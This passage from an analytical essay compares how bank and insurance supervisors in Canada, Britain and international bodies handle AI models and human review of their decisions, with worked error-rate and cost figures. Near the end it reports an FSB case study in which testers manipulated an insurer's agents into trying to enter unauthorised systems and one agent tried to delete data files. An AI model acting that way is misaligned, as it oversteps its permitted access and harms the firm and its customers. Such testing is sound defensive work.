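Canada took a different approach to scope. According to the law firm Blakes, OSFI published the final E-23 on 11 September 2025. It takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to both banks and insurers. Its definition of a model includes AI methods that process data to generate results, which is broad enough to cover a language model that drafts credit assessments. When firms asked for a narrower definition, OSFI replied that it had kept this one "intentionally broad".

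Under E-23, a firm rates each model's inherent risk, before any controls, and uses that rating to decide how closely to review and monitor the model. OSFI doesn't expect firms to base their main oversight on the risk that remains after controls. A Canadian bank therefore couldn't move a home loan tool into a lower tier because credit officers sign off on its decisions. The reliance factor in Singapore's draft might have allowed this.

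People independent of a model's developers must review the model when it is new, when it or its data change significantly, when its performance breaches a limit, and at regular intervals. Monitoring should cover outside changes too, such as a new version of a supplier's software. Firms also need plans for a model that fails or becomes unavailable.

E-23 is much more specific than APRA's letter, but it focuses on the model. Its "model reviewer" examines the model's design and performance, and is not the credit officer who reads the drafts. A bank could follow the guideline closely without ever measuring how many errors that officer catches.

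### Why methods for scoring models fit language models badly

Conceptual soundness is hard to check when nobody can trace how a model reached its answer. The American guidance accepts that, for some models, comparing results with those of another model may be more practical. A bank could do the same with a language model, though the two models might share a weakness.

Outcomes analysis is harder to adapt because a credit assessment contains many statements, and whether the borrower repays reveals little about the accuracy of any of them. A borrower may repay even though the draft overstated her income, or default because of an illness nobody could have foreseen.

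The bank therefore has to check the facts in the drafts, but measuring accuracy per fact can make the tool look more reliable than it is. Small error rates add up across the facts in a draft, as they do across an agent's steps. If each draft contains 12 important facts, a supplier could truthfully advertise 99% accuracy for a tool that makes a mistake in about one draft in nine.

Because a language model can give different answers to the same request, one test run isn't enough. A bank could run 100 old applications through the tool five times each and count how many get different recommendations across the runs. If six do, the tool is unreliable on those applications even if its average accuracy is high, and similar ones should go to an officer for a full assessment.

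Model risk management also starts from a clear statement of what a model is for. A scoring model does one job, but a bank might use the same language model to draft credit assessments, answer customers and summarise complaints. Xiao (2026), in *Model risk in the age of generative AI*, describes banks racing to understand the risks of such multi-purpose tools. An inventory with a single line for the model would hide most of these risks, so the bank needs a line for each use. It also needs to record that the uses share a model, because one bad update could affect them all at once.

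According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's examiner framework treats the older principles as potentially instructive but would let banks adapt the scope, frequency and independence of their checks. This seems right, because yearly validation makes little sense for a model that changes every few months, but independent testing by people who can stop a launch is as useful for a language model as it was for a scoring model.

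### When the bank can't see inside the model

Checking is even harder when a supplier owns the model. The American guidance acknowledges that suppliers may not disclose a model's code, data or methods, but still describes it as sound practice for a bank to understand the model's design and development data. For a large language model, the bank may be unable to learn much about either. The company that sold the tool may lack this information too if it built the tool on another company's model.

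Contracts can fix part of this. A bank can ask its supplier for notice of changes, the right to keep the old version for a few months, prompt reports of incidents, and access to records of its own use. APRA found little evidence of such terms, including those covering incidents and changes to how suppliers handle data. Canadian firms will have to negotiate too, since E-23 is likely to make already complicated contracts more complex, according to Barry Sookman's *OSFI E-23 Guideline and Its Impact on Financial Institutions*.

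A contract can't make a supplier disclose something it doesn't know, such as why an update made the model worse at reading blurred payslips. A right to audit is little use to a bank without staff who can carry out the audit. Any compensation the contract provides comes after customers have been harmed.

Banks can also rely on outside testers. The OCC's *Supplemental Examination Procedures for Risk Management of Third-Party Relationships* lists independent reports on suppliers among the documents examiners may request, along with contracts, complaint logs and testing plans. An independent report may show that a supplier has good security and careful staff, but it is unlikely to show how well the supplier's tool reads the payslips of the bank's customers.

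The bank can test that itself without seeing inside the model. It could keep 100 old applications with known debts and run them through the tool every night. If the updated tool leaves out a debt in 5% of applications, there is a more than 99% chance that at least one of the 100 will reveal the fault (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). The bank would probably have found it in March, the day after the update, instead of in July. It would need to compare the facts in the drafts, not the wording, which can vary from night to night anyway. It should also regularly replace some of the applications and keep the whole set out of the supplier's training data, or the tool might do well only on applications it has already seen.

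Such a test detects only the kinds of fault that its files can reveal. It can't show whether the supplier had permission to use its training data, or whether the model will behave the same way next week.

An exit plan lets the bank stop using a tool whose problems it can't fix. OSFI suggests keeping a retired model for a while as a fallback. This works for a model on the bank's own computers, but not for one that a supplier can switch off. Moving to a second supplier may not help if both suppliers use the same underlying model.

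The bank also needs enough staff to carry out its plan for switching the tool off. If it handles 1,500 applications a month and an officer needs half an hour to review each AI draft, the work takes 750 hours, or five officers working 150 hours each. Without the tool, each application takes two hours, so the bank would need 3,000 hours, or 20 officers. A written plan that doesn't explain where the other 15 would come from is weak evidence that the bank could switch the tool off. The bank could get better evidence by turning the tool off for one day each quarter and recording how many applications its officers complete and how many mistakes they make.

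## Should supervisors require a person or a result?

Once a bank can measure how many errors its loan tool makes and how many its officers catch, a supervisor can protect borrowers in two ways. It can require a person to take part in each important decision, as California does for denials of medical care. Or it can set a standard for the results and let the bank decide how to meet it. Under that approach, a bank with a very accurate tool could use it without human involvement.

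### The argument from errors

The usual argument for requiring a person has four premises:

1. Errors in these decisions do serious harm.
2. A person in the process will notice enough of them.
3. That person can act in time.
4. The harm avoided is worth more than the cost and delay.

Few people would dispute the first premise, since wrongly refusing someone a mortgage can do serious harm. But it supports anything that reduces errors, including better software, and loan officers make harmful mistakes too. Defenders can reply that software errors are worse because a model repeats them across the whole bank, but that is a better reason for monitoring the model than for having an officer read every file.

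The second premise is the weakest, since reviewers in experiments often missed most of the errors. The best counterexample is the Chinese lender whose officers did better than its AI on average, helped by what they learned from talking to applicants. So the premise seems to hold for some jobs but not others. A supervisor could deal with this by asking each firm to measure the share of errors its reviewers catch. But it would then be requiring a result as well as a person, because a bank with an officer reviewing every file would still fail if those officers caught only 20% of errors.

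Firms have some control over how much time a reviewer gets. Nobody can review a card payment that takes milliseconds, but a bank can slow down the actions that are hardest to undo. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, suggested ways to do this in the June draft of its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). A firm could deny AI agents direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to make the payment, or require two approvals above a certain value. If a bank holds a $300,000 transfer for an hour, an employee has time to phone the customer. But the delay might also make the customer miss the settlement on a house, so it belongs among the costs in the fourth premise.

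Those costs can be compared with the benefits. Let *e* again be the share of drafts that are wrong, *c* the share of those that reviewers correct, and *f* the share of good drafts they spoil. If each wrong decision does harm worth *H* and each review costs *k*, review is worthwhile when

*H* × [*ec* − (1 − *e*)*f*] > *k*.

Suppose a home loan tool gets 5% of its drafts wrong, and officers correct 60% of those but introduce errors into 1% of the correct drafts. Review then prevents a net total of about two wrong decisions per 100 files. If a wrong decision does $20,000 of harm, review is worth $410 per file, while half an hour of an officer's time at $60 an hour costs $30. For a storm claim with $200 at stake, the same review would be worth about $4, less than the $5 cost of five minutes of an officer's time.

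The home loan review would pay for itself even if the harm were only $1,500, so the difficulty of putting a price on a lost house hardly matters here. The detection rate matters much more. If officers correct 20% of the errors instead of 60%, the benefit falls from $410 to $10 per file, and the review is no longer worth its cost. The fourth premise is therefore easy to defend for large decisions, but only if the second premise is true.

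### When the model is better than its reviewers

The formula also explains the opposite worry, that as models improve, compulsory review will lead to worse decisions than the model would make alone. Review reduces errors only if *e* is greater than *f*/(*c* + *f*), which is about 1.6% for the officers who correct 60% of errors and spoil 1% of good drafts. If a tool's error rate is lower than that, a law requiring an officer to review every file would harm more applicants than it protects, assuming that both kinds of error are equally harmful.

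*Rise of the Machines*, by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, describes an American car lender that randomly assigned applications to human underwriters or an algorithm. The algorithm's loans earned about 10% more profit and defaulted less often. This is good evidence that a machine can outperform experienced staff, though profit is the lender's measure of a good decision, and an applicant might prefer another. The Chinese lender's results point the other way, so a supervisor can't assume that either the officer or the machine is better.

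A defender of compulsory review might argue that it protects against a sudden fault in the tool. Suppose the tool is normally wrong 1% of the time, but a bad update raises this to 10% until the supplier fixes it. With the same officers, review prevents about five errors per 100 files during the fault and adds about 0.4 per 100 the rest of the time. Review reduces errors overall if the tool is faulty for more than about 7% of the year, or 26 days.

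This defence assumes that officers who have seen months of nearly faultless drafts will still catch 60% of the errors when the fault appears. Research on attention makes that doubtful. The nightly test on 100 old applications would probably find such a fault sooner and more cheaply. Review might also keep officers in practice in case the bank has to switch the tool off, but having officers write some assessments without a draft would do that better.

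A supervisor could reduce both risks by requiring human review at first and letting the firm stop once it meets a published standard. The firm would have to show, on a sample the lending department didn't choose, that the tool alone made fewer serious errors than the tool with its reviewers. The review would resume after a major update. Hong Kong's "early stage" for generative AI works a little like this, but without the published standard.

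### A human judgement and someone to answer

If a model made no errors, the argument from errors would no longer justify involving a human. People might still want a human involved for two other reasons, which supervisors and firms often confuse with that argument.

One argument for requiring a person is that customers are owed a human judgement. A family refused a mortgage may want a person to listen to them, understand what the house means to them and give a reason. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts that a general right of this kind is justified. He suggests that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision might serve people better, and an applicant whom a prejudiced officer turned down would probably agree.

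Even people who accept such a right should want more than a signature, because an officer who approves a draft in 96 seconds hasn't listened to the customer. This argument best supports offering every customer a conversation with someone who can change the decision. British data protection law already comes close to this by letting customers ask for human intervention after an automated decision. A customer happy with an instant approval could decline the conversation, but couldn't sensibly waive a check that protects the bank's depositors from bad loans.

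The other reason is that someone must be answerable, which requires an accountable person but not necessarily a human decision-maker. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB had suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important than having a human in the loop. This is close to APRA's 2024 position.

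The need to hold someone accountable can even be a reason not to have a token reviewer, who may become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame in place of the executive who chose the tool. But accountability does little for a borrower while the fault continues, especially if regulators take five years to impose a fine, as they did in the TSB case. A supervisor that relies on accountability also needs a way to find errors early.

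### Green's criticism

Requiring human oversight may also make an institution more willing to adopt a bad system. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people generally can't do the oversight assigned to them. Because the promise of a human check provides "a false sense of security", he argues, the policies create "a loophole" that lets government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid blame for the harm.

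For example, a bank's risk manager might tell a committee that the loan tool misstates income in 5% of drafts. The head of lending might reply that an officer reads every draft, and the committee might then approve the tool without asking how many of those errors the officers catch. If no officer read the drafts, the committee would have to decide whether a 5% error rate was acceptable.

Under Green's proposal, an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that any human oversight it planned would work. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

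Banks could adopt the first stage fairly easily. Before launch, a bank would use planted errors to test both the tool and the officers, and its risk function would reject the launch if the officers caught too few errors. The second stage is harder to transfer, because borrowers don't elect a bank's board. A supervisor could give the approval on the public's behalf, but it would need many more specialists to examine every loan tool and claims agent, and its approval might become a new source of false security for firms.

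Later writers have mostly accepted Green's evidence and tried to make human oversight work by designing it better. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price warn lawmakers against assuming that pairing a person with a machine will combine the strengths of both. They argue that the law should first define the person's role, such as correcting errors, protecting someone's dignity or taking responsibility, and then create the conditions for that person to fulfil it. Johann Laux, in a 2023 article on the EU's AI Act, proposes building institutions on the assumption that overseers will fail, for instance by having several people share a decision and justify it. In a bank, that could mean having a second officer independently assess one loan in twenty.

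These replies describe good oversight persuasively, but they don't show that banks will pay for it. In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, professionals who received discriminatory advice went on to discriminate, which supports Green's first claim. The second claim is harder to test, because a researcher would have to find out which systems an institution would have rejected without the promise of a human check.

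Green's proposal also needs a comparison between the tool and the bank's existing process. A tool that is wrong in 5% of cases would be more accurate than the officers it would assist if they are wrong in 8%. If a bank has to justify only the software, it may keep its existing process even when that process is worse.

### Principles, guidelines and rules on results

A supervisor that wants better decisions must also choose how to write its expectations. It could adopt a general principle, such as "treat borrowers fairly", and leave each bank to work out whether it needs an officer. It could issue guidelines specific to AI, as Singapore's MAS has done. Or it could set a rule on results, for example that no more than 1% of a lender's refusals may be wrong when an independent assessor checks them.

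Under the rule on results, a bank gains nothing from an officer who clicks "approve" without reading, and it can drop a human review that does more harm than good. But a refused applicant makes no repayments that could show whether the refusal was right, so the independent assessor also has to make a judgement. The rule would need to cover wrongful approvals as well, or banks would approve doubtful applicants to keep their refusal figures down.

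Small firms would also struggle to prove that they comply. A sample of 300 refusals with no errors is barely enough to rule out an error rate of 1%. A mutual bank that refuses 20 people a month would take 15 months to collect that many, and its supplier might change the model several times in that period. A requirement to have a competent person read each refusal is cheaper for a small lender to follow and easier to inspect.

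Principles last longer than AI-specific guidelines because they don't depend on the technology, but they leave firms uncertain. A bank may learn what "fairly" required only after a regulator objects. AI-specific guidelines reduce that uncertainty, but they can go out of date, and firms may follow their wording while forgetting their purpose. The choice also affects who bears the consequences of mistakes. Under a principle, customers may be harmed before anyone establishes what the firm should have done, while a detailed rule can make firms pay for reviews that help nobody.

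### Britain's refusal to write AI rules

The UK has tried harder than most countries to rely on principles. BCLP's *AI Regulation in Financial Services* (2025) reports that Jessica Rusu, a senior official at the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that the regulator did not intend to "introduce prescriptive AI rules". According to Linklaters, the FCA argues that its rulebook is already flexible enough. The FCA relies mainly on the regime for senior managers and on the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

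The Consumer Duty concerns outcomes, but as a principle it sets no error rate. If a lender's tool wrongly refused hundreds of self-employed applicants, the FCA could object whether or not an officer had signed the files. But the lender couldn't determine from the Duty, before launching the tool, whether it needed an officer.

The Treasury Committee criticised this approach in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January. It concluded that the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury "are not doing enough to manage the risks" of AI, and blamed their "wait and see" attitude, according to *Financial services exposed to ‘serious harm’ from AI risks* (Jones, 2026). *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that the committee wanted the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on how consumer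 protection rules apply to AI and how well senior managers must understand the systems they oversee. The committee also wanted the FCA and the Bank to run stress tests of market shocks caused by automated systems.

The two sides were closer than the committee's language suggests, since these recommendations would keep the FCA's principles and explain them better. Firms disagreed about how much explanation they wanted. TheCityUK, an industry body, told the FCA that some members would value non-binding examples based on realistic scenarios, while others wanted clarification only where evidence showed a well-defined problem.

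In June the FCA reaffirmed that it did not intend to introduce AI-specific rules, according to Buzzacott's *AI in asset management*. By then Sheldon Mills, one of the FCA's executive directors, was leading a review of how AI could change retail finance by 2030. The resulting report, the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), came out on 6 July with seven recommendations. It anticipates that customers and firms will delegate more decisions to AI, which will carry them out within agreed limits.

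Kirk, Toms and colleagues (2026) report in *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* that the review broadly supported the FCA's approach. It concluded that Britain's principles are a credible foundation but that supervision can't remain firm by firm. The reason is that many firms depend on the same AI. Suppose ten lenders each make 1,500 loans a month using the same underlying model, and an update causes a mistake in one loan in 500. Each lender would see three bad files a month and might blame its loan officers. A regulator that could see all ten lenders' files would find 30 with the same mistake. Neither a person checking every file nor an error limit at each lender would reveal that pattern.

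CMS's *The Mills Review* adds that the existing framework may come under increasing strain as AI moves from assisting people to acting for them. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* expected the senior managers regime and the Consumer Duty to stay unchanged, with more explanation of how they apply to autonomous AI. The FCA was also to review which activities it regulates within three to six months. When it announced the Mills Review, the FCA said its "principles-based, outcomes focussed approach" had helped it keep pace with change.

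Two pieces of guidance followed before the committee's deadline. On 19 October the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice drawn from supervision, discussions with the industry and firms' tests of AI with the regulator. It is meant to help firms apply the existing framework, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins's analysis in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, highlighted the risk of depending too much on suppliers.

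David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argued in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the October findings did little to clarify what the regulator expects and that AI exposes a gap in senior managers' accountability. Rundle's clients would benefit from clearer limits on their liability, but his complaint is reasonable. Examples show a firm what the FCA liked elsewhere, but a senior manager still has to guess how much less would be acceptable.

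The second document, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), appeared on 24 November. The FCA addressed it to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms, which makes sense if a customer's agent may come from a company the FCA doesn't regulate. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations*, highlights the FCA's expectation that firms communicate transparently with consumers. Transparency helps customers who can still object more than it helps those whose agent has already moved the money.

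The FCA can therefore say that it produced guidance on time, though critics can object that it leaves the main uncertainty in place. In Australia, APRA also declined to write new rules and then stated an expectation it hasn't defined. But British data protection law already contains a test of meaningful human involvement, and Australian law doesn't. The FCA has less need to explain the loan officer's role when another regulator is defining it.

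### What the international bodies recommend

International standard-setters have mostly avoided telling supervisors to require a person. In July 2025, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), whose members come from more than 200 jurisdictions, published the *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025). The paper proposed no new standards, according to Asia Insurance Review's *IAIS releases final version of its application paper* (2025), and the IAIS presented it as explaining how existing expectations on governance and conduct apply to AI. FST Media reported that the consultation draft placed human oversight under governance and accountability, which fits an accountable person or a monitor better than an assessor who decides each claim.

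The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banking supervision, has said even less. Its June 2026 report on how banks manage technology risks, such as system failures, records that panellists at an industry event recommended more automation, including AI, with "an appropriate level of human oversight and control" (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). This is weak evidence of the Committee's own view, and the word "appropriate" leaves each bank to decide what oversight it needs.

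The FSB went into much more detail in its June draft, which defined meaningful oversight as oversight by people with enough "ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". Incentive is a useful addition to the conditions in European and British law. The FSB suggested rewarding reviewers for the quality of their decisions, assessing whether they are effective, and investigating those who always approve or very often override. A firm that did all this would meet part of Green's demand for evidence, though the draft didn't require the evidence before launch.

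The draft described six forms of oversight and let firms choose among them. In the strictest, a person approves every decision, which the FSB thought might suit cases where accuracy matters more than speed, such as approving a health insurance claim. In four others, people intervene only when necessary, set the limits of an agent's autonomy, switch a system off, or hear customers' appeals. The remaining form, "AI-in-the-loop", uses AI to detect problems and alert people, who stay in control. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* interpreted the draft as a response to the limits of human review at scale. An AI monitor doesn't get tired, but it may have the same faults as the system it monitors if both use the same underlying model.

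The final version, published on 15 October 2026, is stricter on agents. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report, says that the FSB now wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and to oversee higher-risk uses more intensively. An insurer's $2,000 payment limit would be one such trigger. The 12 practices remain voluntary, and DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) notes that smaller firms and lower-risk uses may need less.

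DIGIT also describes a case study in the final report, in which a large life insurer tested its agents and found that people could manipulate them into trying to enter unauthorised systems. During the test, one agent tried to delete data files. A reviewer who saw only finished claims might never have discovered these problems.

The FSB also dropped its draft suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees". It now warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The comparison was somewhat useful because an agent, like an employee, needs an identity, limited access and a supervisor. But an insurer can usually trust a new claims assessor to know that "clear the backlog" doesn't mean closing valid claims, whereas it has to test whether an agent will interpret the instruction the same way.
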